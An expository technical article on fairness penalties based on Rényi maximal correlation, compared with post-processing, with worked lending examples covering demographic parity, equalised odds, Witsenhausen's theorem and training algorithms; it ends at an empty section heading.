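# Rényi correlation penalties for fair deterministic classifiers, compared with randomised post-processing

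## Two ways to make a classifier's decisions independent of group membership

A classifier is a computer program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into categories. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and some American courts consult them to judge how likely a defendant is to offend again. Men and women, or black and white people, fared differently in the world these past cases come from, so a classifier that fits the cases well will often treat the groups differently too, even if nobody intended it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure such differences and try to reduce them.

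Once developers have chosen their data, they have two main options. They can add a training penalty that grows as the decisions depend more on group membership, or they can train the model as usual and adjust its outputs afterwards, sometimes by changing a few decisions at random. Researchers disagree about which works better. *Rényi Fair Inference* (Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues, 2019) reported that its penalty gave higher accuracy than post-processing at the same level of fairness. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) evaluated 11,000 models and found no method that beat post-processing, but it did not test that penalty.

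### A lender and two hundred applicants

Suppose a lender has a model that uses an application to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. This estimate is the soft score. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. This decision is the hard label Ŷ, which is 1 for approval. The true outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays. The protected attribute S is the group characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the decision should not depend. Here S is either A or B.

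| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 28 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 12 | 12 |
| All approved | 60 | 40 |

The lender decides correctly on 76 applicants in each group, so accuracy is 76% in both groups. Whether the decisions are fair depends on the kind of independence required.

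Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal approval rates, or P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B). The most common measure of violation is the difference between these rates. The lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so the difference is 0.20. With more than two groups, Baharlouei and colleagues use the largest difference between any pair.

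Other papers use the p% ratio instead of the difference. It is the smaller rate divided by the larger, here 40/60, or 67%. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, trace it to the "80% rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports as a test of disparate impact (outcomes that harm one group more than another, whatever the intention). The lender's 67% would fail that test. When approvals are rare, the ratio can show a large gap even though the difference is small. Rates of 6% and 4% also give a ratio of 67%, but a difference of only 0.02.

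Deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs seldom achieves parity, because other features carry much the same information. When Baharlouei and colleagues removed gender from Adult, a US census dataset, and retrained a logistic regression to identify high earners, the p% ratio was still only 31%.

Demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate classifier. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the applicants who will repay, 60 in group A and 40 in group B, and would show the same violation of 0.20 as the fallible model in the table. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also objected that a lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each.

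They proposed equalised odds instead, which requires Ŷ to be independent of S given Y. Approval rates must be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. The lender approves 48 of 60 repayers in group A and 28 of 40 in group B, so the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70. The false positive rates, which are the approval rates for defaulters, are 0.30 and 0.20. Both differences are 0.10, but papers combine them in different ways. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds them, which gives 0.20, while Cruz and Hardt take the larger, which gives 0.10. Two papers may therefore report values for "equalised odds violation" that differ by a factor of two for the same decisions.

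Equal opportunity applies equalised odds only to people whose true outcome is favourable, so Ŷ must be independent of S given Y = 1. The violation is the difference in true positive rates, which is 0.10 for the lender. Both conditions are attractive because the perfect lender satisfies them, but this also means they depend on Y being recorded accurately.

### Deterministic and randomised classifiers

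*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) defines a deterministic classifier as a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of features and group. A randomised classifier instead assigns each combination a probability of receiving 1, and the decision is drawn at random with that probability. Every deterministic classifier is also a randomised one whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the best randomised classifier is at least as accurate as the best deterministic one under the same fairness condition. Without a fairness condition, randomising does not improve accuracy. In lending, for example, approving everyone whose true probability of repayment is at least one half is already optimal among classifiers of both types.

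Randomisation can improve accuracy considerably under demographic parity. One of their examples is equivalent to a case with eight loan applicants. The four in group A have identical files, and three of them will repay. In group B, two applicants have that same file, and one of them will repay. The other two have a different file and will default. A deterministic rule must approve all of group A or none of it, and parity then requires the same decision for all of group B. Either way, four of the eight decisions are wrong. Suppose the lender instead approves each member of group A with probability one half, approves the two in group B who have the same file as group A, and refuses the other two. Both groups then have an expected approval rate of 50%, and the expected number of errors falls to three.

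With randomisation, people with identical files can receive different decisions, and the same person might receive a different decision on another day. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge this drawback.

Randomisation helps in this example because many people have identical features. When there are dozens of features, a deterministic rule can divide a group at almost any point. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) compares randomised and deterministic versions of two methods on four datasets under demographic parity. On Adult, one method reached 82.82% accuracy with randomisation and 82.74% without. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in all eight comparisons; the deterministic version was slightly more accurate in six and slightly less fair in seven. The theoretical advantage of randomisation is therefore hard to detect on such data.

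### Penalties and post-processing

A training penalty, or regulariser, is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. Baharlouei and colleagues minimise the ordinary prediction loss plus λ times the square of the maximal correlation between Ŷ and S, a measure of dependence that is zero exactly when the two are independent. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Raising λ brings Ŷ and S closer to independence but usually reduces accuracy.

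Developers penalise a smoother substitute for the p% ratio, commonly one computed from soft scores. Penalising the ratio itself would be simpler, but as Zafar and colleagues explain, it changes only when an applicant crosses the threshold. Its gradient is zero between crossings, so gradient-based training cannot use it. The finished model does not need an applicant's group as an input.

Post-processing changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the new decision may depend only on the model's output, the protected attribute and chance. The lender might set a lower threshold for group B, or choose among some applicants at random. This works on any model that produces scores, including one bought from a supplier who keeps the training data private. It requires knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made, which *ABCFair* (Defrance,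 Buyl and De Bie, 2024) describes as often infeasible in practice. Post-processing does not always involve chance. Hardt and colleagues show that separate thresholds for each group are enough for equal opportunity when the model produces a score, whereas equalised odds may require randomised thresholds.

### Reading a trade-off curve

Each setting of λ produces one model, with one accuracy and one violation. Plotting these pairs as λ varies gives the method's trade-off curve. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) defines the ideal curve as the smallest violation that any model of a given class can achieve at each level of accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) describes the models on such a frontier as those for which improving either fairness or accuracy would worsen the other.

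One accuracy figure and one fairness figure per method are often not enough to rank two methods. The lender's model has 76% accuracy and a difference in approval rates of 0.20. A competitor's model might have 73% accuracy and a difference of 0.05. The competitor's method may be worse, or it may be just as good but run at a stricter fairness setting. Finding out requires tuning both methods to a difference of 0.05 and comparing their accuracies, or tuning both to 73% accuracy and comparing their differences in approval rates.

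Cruz and Hardt argue that many published comparisons of post-processing with other fairness methods were flawed. Researchers usually required exact equality between groups from post-processing but allowed the other methods some inequality, which let those methods keep more accuracy. Many also applied the methods to different underlying models, so the benefit of a better model could be mistaken for the benefit of a better fairness method.

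The random choice of test cases also affects the results. Taufiq and colleagues evaluated one model on two test samples from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, and obtained two visibly different curves. Between accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66, one curve looked clearly worse, even though both came from the same model.

With n test cases, Hoeffding's inequality puts a classifier's true accuracy within √(ln(2/α)/(2n)) of its measured accuracy with probability at least 1 − α. Baharlouei and colleagues tested on 200 people from the German Credit dataset, which gives a margin of nearly ten percentage points at 95% confidence. For their 16,000 test cases from Adult, the margin is about one point. The bound is conservative, and two methods tested on the same people share part of the error, but a lead of one or two points on German Credit is still very weak evidence that one method is more accurate.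 Estimating the best achievable tradeoff between fairness and accuracy is harder still. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) attempts this from limited data.

Accuracy on these curves measures how often predictions match recorded outcomes. Defrance and colleagues point out that if the records are biased, a fairer model will score worse partly because it reproduces less of that bias.

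### The datasets

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues counted how many of 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 used each dataset. The last column below gives their counts; the sizes and protected attributes come from Le Quy and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Rows | Protected attributes | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether a person in the US earned over $50,000 (1994) | 48,842 | Sex, race, age | 118 |
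| COMPAS | Whether a Florida defendant reoffends within two years (2013–2014) | 7,214 | Race, sex | 81 |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower is a good credit risk (1973–1975) | 1,000 | Sex, age | 35 |
| Communities and Crime | The rate of violent crime in a US community (1995) | 1,994 | Race | 26 |
| Bank | Whether a customer of a Portuguese bank takes out a term deposit (2008–2013) | 45,211 | Age, marital status | 19 |

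Each row in Communities and Crime describes a place rather than a person. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the dataset's crime data to the 1990 LEMAS survey and to FBI figures for 1995. Researchers still use these datasets, and *FairRF* (2026) reports tests on the other four.

The German Credit dataset combines sex and marital status in a single variable. One value covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from the variable. Fabris and colleagues list the penalty paper by Baharlouei and colleagues among the many that still used sex from this dataset.

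The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS data to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants for risk. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, object that the data record re-arrest rather than re-offence, and that policing differs by neighbourhood and race. True positive rates that are equal in the data may therefore be unequal for actual re-offending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a simpler mistake. ProPublica applied a two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which kept too many reoffenders and inflated the recidivism rate. Two algorithms can still be compared on faulty labels, since both use the same ones, but the difference in their results supports hardly any conclusion about defendants.

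The $50,000 income threshold in the Adult dataset affects the comparison between the two methods. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among black people and the 89th among women. Because so few people in those two groups earn more than that, a model can be accurate for them by predicting a low income nearly every time. A logistic regression reaches 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% for women.

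When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with an income threshold of around $25,000, close to the median, models lost significantly more accuracy in meeting demographic parity or equal opportunity. Adult's original threshold therefore makes this loss look smaller than it would be with a more typical one. The effectiveness of each method they tried also varied with the threshold.

They offered replacements from recent census surveys, including ACSIncome, which has 1.66 million rows. Cruz and Hardt ran their main experiments on these newer datasets, whereas Baharlouei and colleagues used Adult, Bank and German Credit, so the evidence for the two sides of the disagreement comes largely from different data.

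## What maximal correlation measures

Baharlouei and colleagues penalise a squared maximal correlation, which extends ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of two numerical variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the data follow a straight line. It is awkward to use for fairness because race has no natural numerical values and a decision can depend on age without rising or falling steadily with it.

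Maximal correlation avoids both difficulties by considering every way of turning the values into numbers. Let f assign a number to each value of X, and let g assign a number to each value of Y. The maximal correlation of X and Y is

ρ(X, Y) = sup E[f(X) g(Y)], subject to E[f(X)] = E[g(Y)] = 0 and E[f(X)²] = E[g(Y)²] = 1.

E is the average over the population, and sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no choice of f and g can exceed. The conditions give f(X) and g(Y) mean zero and variance one, so the average of their product is their Pearson correlation. Reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of the correlation, so the supremum is never negative. If one variable is constant, no function of it has variance one, and ρ is 0 by convention. If a lender approves everybody, its decisions therefore have a maximal correlation of zero with every attribute.

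### When Pearson correlation is zero and maximal correlation is one

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into three age bands of equal size and codes them as S = −1 for the young, 0 for the middle-aged and 1 for the old. The lender approves the middle-aged and nobody else, so the decision Ŷ is 1 when S = 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of S is 0. The product S × Ŷ is also 0 for every applicant, because Ŷ is 0 whenever S is not. The covariance and the Pearson correlation are therefore both 0, even though the age band alone determines every decision.

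Let f assign √2 to the middle-aged band and −1/√2 to the other two, and let g assign √2 to approval and −1/√2 to refusal. Both functions have mean zero and variance one, and f(S) equals g(Ŷ) for every applicant. Their correlation is therefore 1, and so is the maximal correlation.

*On Measures of Dependence* (Rényi, 1959) gives a smooth example of the same failure. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = 5X³ − 3X, then X determines Y but their Pearson correlation is 0. Maximal correlation also detects partial dependence. For a point chosen uniformly from a disc, the horizontal and vertical coordinates have a Pearson correlation of 0 and a maximal correlation of 1/3. The squares of the coordinates have a correlation of −1/3, because a point far to the side cannot also be far up or down, and reversing the sign of one square gives the maximal value.

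### Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi

The measure carries three names. Hermann Hirschfeld introduced it for variables with finitely many values in *A Connection between Correlation and Contingency* (1935), which starts from a table of joint probabilities. Hans Gebelein treated continuous distributions in 1941 and coined the term "maximal correlation". Alfréd Rényi then put the measure on a general footing and compared it with its rivals. He listed seven properties that a measure of dependence should have:

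- A. It has a value for every pair of variables, provided neither is constant.
- B. It is symmetric in the two variables.
- C. It lies between 0 and 1.
- D. It is 0 if and only if the variables are independent.
- E. It is 1 if either variable is a function of the other.
- F. Relabelling the values of either variable one-to-one does not change it.
- G. For jointly normal variables it equals the absolute Pearson correlation.

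Property D, that ρ = 0 exactly when X and Y are independent, matters most for fairness because demographic parity is an independence condition. If X and Y are independent, the average of f(X)g(Y) is the product of the averages of f(X) and g(Y), which is 0, so ρ = 0. Conversely, suppose ρ = 0, so that no function of X is correlated with any function of Y. Rényi takes the function that is 1 when X < a and 0 otherwise, and the function that is 1 when Y < b and 0 otherwise. Since these two are uncorrelated, P(X < a and Y < b) = P(X < a) × P(Y < b). This holds for every a and b, so X and Y are independent.

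Property F means that it doesn't matter how the lender codes race or marital status. Rényi notes that property E works in one direction only, since the maximal correlation can be 1 even when neither variable determines the other. Suppose a lender refers everyone in group C to a human underwriter and decides on groups A and B by tossing a coin. An applicant from A may be approved or refused, and an approved applicant may come from A or B. But applicants are referred exactly when they belong to C, so ρ = 1.

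Rényi also credited E. H. Linfoot's measure, √(1 − e^(−2I)), with all seven properties. Here I is the mutual information, the amount of information each variable carries about the other. Bell (1962), in *Mutual Information and Maximal Correlation as Measures of Dependence*, states that only maximal correlation has all seven. Linfoot's measure fails property E, for example, when X and Y both record the same fair coin toss. I is then ln 2 and the measure is √(3/4), or about 0.87, but property E requires 1.

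The seven properties are one possible choice, and *New Axioms for Dependence Measure and Powerful Tests* (2024) proposes others. Mutual information also has property D, since it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, chose maximal correlation because it extends fairness measurement to attributes such as age in years, though for these the developer has to estimate maximal correlation from data. It remains a standard point of comparison, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a newer penalty with it and with other methods.

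### Witsenhausen's theorem

Searching through every pair of functions sounds hopeless, and Rényi himself named difficulty of calculation as the measure's drawback. For variables with finitely many values, however, Hans Witsenhausen's theorem of 1975 reduces the search to a routine matrix calculation. Build a matrix Q with one row for each value of X and one column for each value of Y, and with entries

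Q(x, y) = p(x, y) / √(p(x) p(y)),

where p(x, y) is the joint probability and p(x) and p(y) are the separate ones. The maximal correlation is the second largest singular value of Q. (The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The second is the greatest factor for vectors at right angles to the one it stretches most.)

Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues (2013) give a short proof in *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality*. Write u(x) = f(x)√p(x) and v(y) = g(y)√p(y). The average of f(X)g(Y) is then the sum of u(x) Q(x, y) v(y) over all cells. Since f and g have mean zero and variance one, u and v have length one, u is perpendicular to the vector with entries √p(x), and v is perpendicular to the vector with entries √p(y). Those two vectors correspond to constant functions and are the singular vectors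 for the largest singular value of Q, which is always 1. With constant functions excluded, the largest average that f(X)g(Y) can reach is the second-largest singular value.

The lender in the earlier example approved 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. The joint probabilities are 0.3 for an approved member of A, 0.2 for a refused one, 0.2 for an approved member of B and 0.3 for a refused one. All four separate probabilities are 0.5, so each entry of Q is the joint probability divided by 0.5:

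| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A matrix of this symmetric form has singular values 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The maximal correlation ρ is 0.2, so the penalty is λ × 0.04. Here ρ equals the difference in approval rates because both groups are the same size and the lender approves half of all applicants.

### Chi-squared dependence

A larger table has further singular values, which the maximal correlation leaves out. Suppose another lender has three groups of 100 applicants and three possible decisions:

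| | Approved | Referred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Group B | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Group C | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Every row and column adds up to 100, so the entries of Q are the counts divided by 100. The singular values are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the maximal correlation is 0.3.

The singular vectors also give the best f and g once each entry is divided by the square root of its probability, as *The Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2014) shows. Here f gives groups A, B and C the values 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and g gives the same values to approval, referral and refusal. This pair captures the main pattern, in which A does better than C. The third singular value belongs to a weaker pattern, in which the lender refers group B more often than A or C. In *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020) use the term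 "maximal correlations" for all the singular values after the first, and penalise several at once.

Chi-squared dependence counts every pattern. It compares each joint probability with what independence would give:

χ²(X, Y) = Σ (p(x, y) − p(x)p(y))² / (p(x)p(y)) = Σ p(x, y)² / (p(x)p(y)) − 1.

The last sum is the sum of the squared entries of Q, which for any matrix equals the sum of the squared singular values. The first singular value is 1, and subtracting 1 removes its square, so χ² is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. For the three-group lender, χ² is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, while the squared maximal correlation is 0.09.

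It follows that ρ² ≤ χ². Rényi gave this inequality in 1959 for the square root of χ², which he called the mean square contingency. *Maximal Correlation Secrecy* (2014) gives the reverse bound χ² ≤ (m − 1)ρ², where m is the smaller of the two variables' numbers of values. With three groups and three decisions, χ² is at most 2ρ². When either variable has two values, there is only one singular value after the first, so χ² = ρ².

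*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) penalises χ² under the name exponential Rényi mutual information. It gives the inequality ρ² ≤ χ² without the square, as ρ ≤ χ², with equality for two groups. The two-group lender is a counterexample, since ρ is 0.2 and χ² is 0.04. The error does not affect the penalty, which is still zero exactly at independence, but it would mislead anyone converting between ρ and χ².

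Lee and colleagues object that Baharlouei and colleagues penalise only the largest singular value, ρ. In the three-group example this leaves out a tenth of χ². The omission matters less as λ grows, because the other singular values cannot exceed ρ, so they must be small whenever it is. For a yes-or-no decision, penalising ρ² is the same as penalising χ², however many groups there are. If two such methods perform differently on Adult, the difference must come from how they estimate or minimise the penalty.

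Both measures are also closely related to mutual information when dependence is weak. Lee and colleagues cite a result that mutual information is then about half the sum of the squared singular values after the first. For the two-group lender, that sum is 0.04, so the approximation gives 0.0200, and the actual mutual information is 0.0201 nats. Chi-squared dependence also belongs to the f-divergences, a large family of measures that average a convex function of the ratio p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)). *f-FERM* (Baharlouei, Patel and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists six f-divergences that are zero exactly when the variables are independent and could serve as penalties. The choice among them affects how heavily a partial violation counts, but all six treat independence as perfect fairness.

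### Two groups and a yes-or-no decision

With two groups and two decisions, f takes only two values, and the conditions of mean zero and variance one determine them up to sign. The same holds for g. The maximal correlation is therefore the absolute Pearson correlation of Ŷ and S, both coded as 0 and 1. *Tensorizing maximal correlations* (2010) gives the equivalent formula in terms of cell probabilities.

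A more useful form contains the gap in approval rates. Let q be the share of people in group A, let a and b be the approval rates of groups A and B, and let p be the overall rate, so that p = qa + (1 − q)b. The covariance of Ŷ and S is the probability of being an approved member of A, minus the product of the separate probabilities:

qa − qp = q(a − p) = q(1 − q)(a − b).

The standard deviations are √(q(1 − q)) for group membership and √(p(1 − p)) for the decision. Dividing by both gives

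ρ = |a − b| × √( q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)) ).

Pearson correlation is therefore also zero exactly when the decision and the group are independent in this case. Any dependence between a hard label and two groups is linear, so Baharlouei and colleagues' criticism that Pearson correlation captures only linear dependence does not apply here. It does apply to the penalty of Zafar and colleagues, who correlate the protected attribute with each applicant's distance from the model's decision boundary. That distance takes many values and can be uncorrelated with sex even when the decisions depend on sex.

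Under this formula, the same gap in approval rates also gives a larger ρ when approvals are rare. With groups of equal size, approval rates of 6% and 4% give ρ = 0.046, while rates of 51% and 49% give ρ = 0.020. The squared penalty is about five times larger in the first case. In this respect ρ is more like the p% ratio than the plain difference in rates.

Baharlouei and colleagues prove another formula for two groups, which amounts to a guessing game. Someone who sees only the decision tries to predict which group the applicant belongs to, coded as 0 or 1. Without the decision, the smallest possible mean squared error is q(1 − q). With the decision it falls to some smaller number γ, and

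ρ² = 1 − γ / (q(1 − q)).

The squared maximal correlation is therefore the fraction by which seeing the decision reduces the guesser's squared error. For the two-group lender, the error is 0.25 before the guesser sees the decision. Group A makes up 60% of approved applicants and 40% of refused applicants, so the remaining error is γ = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is a 4% reduction, which agrees with ρ² = 0.04.

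For equalised odds, Baharlouei and colleagues compute the squared maximal correlation separately for each true outcome and add the results. In the two-group lender example, 60% of the people who would repay are in A. The lender approved 80% of them and 70% of those in the other group, which gives ρ² = 0.013. Among people who would default, ρ² is also 0.013, so the penalty is λ × 0.026. Equal opportunity uses only the term for people who would repay.

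### Small minorities

The factor q(1 − q) is largest when the groups are equal and shrinks towards zero as one of them becomes small. Take approval rates of 0.4 in one group and 0.2 in the other. With equal groups the overall rate is 0.3, and ρ = 0.2 × √(0.25/0.21) = 0.218. If the group with the rate of 0.4 makes up only 5% of people, the overall rate is 0.21, and ρ = 0.2 × √(0.0475/0.1659) = 0.107. The squared penalty falls from 0.048 to 0.011, about a quarter, although the gap is the same. It falls further still if the minority is the group with the lower rate:

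| Minority's share of people | ρ if the minority's rate is 0.4 | ρ² | ρ if the minority's rate is 0.2 | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.187 | 0.035 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 5% | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.002 |

The pattern arises because an applicant's group is easy to guess when one group is very small. If 1% of applicants belong to the minority, guessing "majority" is right 99% of the time, and learning that an applicant was refused hardly improves that accuracy.

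A low maximal correlation is therefore weak evidence that a small group is doing as well as everyone else. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap can be as large as ρ / (2√(q(1 − q))). When ρ = 0.05, this limit is 0.05 for equal groups, 0.11 for a minority of 5% and 0.25 for a minority of 1%. Lowy and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also covers many groups and many possible decisions. The difference between a group's rate and the overall rate is at most √χ² divided by the smallest group's share. For a minority of 5% and √χ² = 0.05, that limit is 1, which any classifier satisfies.

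With more than two groups and a yes-or-no decision, ρ² is the average squared distance of the groups' approval rates from the overall rate p, weighted by group size and divided by p(1 − p). Suppose two groups each make up 48% of applicants and a third makes up 4%. One classifier approves half of each large group and only 20% of the small one. Another approves 56% of the first large group, 44% of the second and 50% of the small one. Both have ρ² = 0.014 and so receive the same penalty, but the demographic parity violation is 0.30 for the first, because of the small group's shortfall, and 0.12 for the second, because of the gap between the large groups.

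Developers who want to protect several attributes at once are likely to have this problem. Baharlouei and colleagues merge sex and race into one attribute with a value for each combination, and some combinations may be rare.

Sampling error adds to the difficulty. Multiplying a sample's χ² by the sample size gives the statistic of the classical chi-squared test for independence. With two groups and two decisions, chance alone pushes this statistic above 3.84 about 5% of the time. Among 200 people, a statistic of 3.84 corresponds to a sample ρ of 0.14. A ρ of 0.218 would exceed that, but the same gap of 0.2 for a minority of 5% gives a ρ of about 0.107, which chance could easily produce.

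A smaller penalty does not always leave a larger gap in the trained model, because making approval rates fairer for a small group may also sacrifice less accuracy. Suppose the lender can adjust each group's approval rate separately, and the accuracy lost within a group grows with the square of the adjustment. Closing a gap then loses the least accuracy when the minority's rate moves most of the way and the majority's moves a little. The total loss is proportional to q(1 − q), the same factor as in the penalty. The two factors cancel, so for a given λ and overall approval rate, the remaining gap does not depend on the size of the minority.

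This cancellation requires a model that can treat the groups separately, but a model trained with the penalty usually does not receive the applicant's group as an input. To approve more of the minority, it has to approve more applicants whose files resemble theirs. If only one in ten of those applicants belongs to the minority, nine in ten of the changed decisions affect the majority. Closing the gap can then reduce accuracy far more than the minority's size would suggest, while the penalty for leaving it open is as small as before. Post-processing that uses the applicant's group can change decisions for the minority alone.

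## Training with the penalty: algorithms and convergence results

A model with parameters θ (in logistic regression, one weight per feature) gives each applicant a soft score for each label. Baharlouei and colleagues choose θ to minimise

E[loss(θ)] + λ ρ²(Ŷ_θ, S).

The training algorithms compute ρ from averages of soft scores instead of shares of hard labels, because those shares have no useful gradient.

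Since ρ is itself the largest correlation over all functions f and g, the full problem has a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ, max over f and g, of E[loss(θ)] + λ (E[f(Ŷ_θ) g(S)])²,

where f(Ŷ_θ) and g(S) have mean zero and variance one. This is a min-max problem. The inner maximum finds the pair of functions that reveals the most dependence in the current model, and the outer minimum changes the model to reduce it. The best pair changes as the model changes. A lender that removes every linear relation between decisions and age may still approve only the middle-aged, and a different g will then reveal the dependence. Training therefore has to revise f and g whenever θ changes, either by solving the inner problem exactly each time or by improving f and g a little at each step.

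### Several groups

When labels and groups are discrete, Witsenhausen's theorem solves the inner problem exactly. Each iteration of Baharlouei and colleagues' first algorithm has three steps:

1. Average the soft scores for each label within each group, and build the matrix Q from these averages.
2. Find the singular vector v that belongs to the second-largest singular value of Q.
3. Hold v fixed and take one gradient step in θ to reduce the loss plus λ‖Qv‖², where ‖Qv‖ is the length of the vector Qv.

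Q has one row per label and one column per group, so step 2 is quick. Step 1 takes longer because it needs a score for every training example.

For the lender with three groups and three decisions, v captures the difference between groups A and C, so the gradient step mainly reduces that difference and barely changes how often the lender refers B. If training brings the leading singular value down from 0.3 to below 0.1, the weaker pattern becomes the stronger one and v switches to it. At the switch the penalty has a kink, like |x| at zero, so it has no gradient there.

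For a smooth objective, an ε-stationary point is one where the gradient has length at most ε, so small changes in θ barely improve the objective. Because the training objective here has kinks, Baharlouei and colleagues apply this definition to its Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of the objective. The envelope's value at θ is the minimum, over all points θ′, of the objective at θ′ plus a term that grows with the distance between θ′ and θ. They show that the algorithm finds an ε-stationary point in this sense within O(ε⁻⁴) iterations, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 16.

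### Two groups, with one update worked out

With two groups the inner problem is simpler. Baharlouei and colleagues start from the guessing game described earlier, in which someone predicts an applicant's group from the decision. Let s be 1 for members of group A and −1 for members of B, and let Fᵢ be an applicant's soft score for label i. The penalty becomes

λ × max over w of the average of Σᵢ (wᵢ s Fᵢ − wᵢ² Fᵢ),

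with one number wᵢ for each label. The maximum has a closed form:

wᵢ = (sum of s Fᵢ over all applicants) / (2 × sum of Fᵢ over all applicants).

For each label i, w_i is group A's share of that label minus one half. The second algorithm computes w from this formula, takes one gradient step in θ with w held fixed, and repeats.

Suppose the two-group lender sees only whether an applicant is salaried or self-employed, and has already trained its model without a penalty.

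| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 80 | 20 |
| Applicants in group B | 40 | 60 |
| Share who repay, and soft score for approval | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.60 in group A and 0.40 in group B, so ρ² is 0.04, as before. The approval scores add up to 60 in A and 40 in B, so w is (60 − 40)/200 = 0.1 for approval and −0.1 for refusal. With these values fixed, raising the approval score of someone in A increases the penalty, and raising the score of someone in B reduces it by the same amount. The gradient step therefore lowers the scores of salaried applicants, who come mostly from A, and raises those of self-employed applicants, who come mostly from B.

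The loss contributes nothing to this first step, because the scores already match the repayment rates. With λ = 10, a step size of 1 and one log-odds parameter for each kind of applicant, the scores move to 0.682 and 0.210. The group averages become 0.588 and 0.399, and ρ² falls to 0.036. On the next iteration w is 0.096 for approval and −0.093 for refusal, and the loss starts to pull the scores back towards 0.70 and 0.20.

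Because group membership is not an input to the model, a step that narrows the gap by favouring B overall still slightly hurts the 40 salaried members of B and helps the 20 self-employed members of A.

The λ in this algorithm also differs from the λ in the original objective. The maximum over w equals q(1 − q)ρ² plus a constant, where q is group A's share of applicants, and Baharlouei and colleagues absorb the factor q(1 − q) into λ. Setting λ to 10 in the algorithm is equivalent to 2.5 in the original objective when the groups are the same size, but 0.475 when one group makes up 5% of applicants. A developer who reuses a λ from balanced data on data with a small minority will therefore apply a much weaker penalty.

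This version converges faster. The best w is unique, so the objective is smooth and the algorithm amounts to ordinary gradient descent. Baharlouei and colleagues prove that it reaches an ε-stationary point in order ε⁻² iterations, provided that the total score for each label stays above some positive constant, since otherwise the formula for w could divide by almost zero. No method that uses only gradients can improve on that order for smooth non-convex problems in general, so in this sense the penalty does not make training harder. The comparison with ε⁻⁴ is not exact, because the faster result measures stationarity with the plain gradient and the slower one with the Moreau envelope.

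The penalty increased training time by 25%, from 731 to 915 seconds, when Baharlouei and colleagues trained a small neural network on Adult. They used batches of 128 people for this network. Their theorems do not cover training in batches, since both algorithms compute their averages over the whole training set.

### Equalised odds

The equalised-odds penalty, λ Σ_y ρ²(Ŷ_θ, S | Y = y), needs a separate w for each true outcome y. In the lender's original table, 48 of the 76 approved repayers and 12 of the 24 refused repayers belong to A. Among repayers, w is therefore 0.132 for approval and 0 for refusal. Among defaulters, it is 0 for approval and −0.132 for refusal. Training requires each past applicant's true outcome, but the finished model does not.

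The sum gives every outcome the same weight, however many people have that outcome. If 95% of applicants repay, the term for defaulters counts as much as the term for repayers, even though it is estimated from only 5% of applicants and is much noisier.

### Continuous attributes

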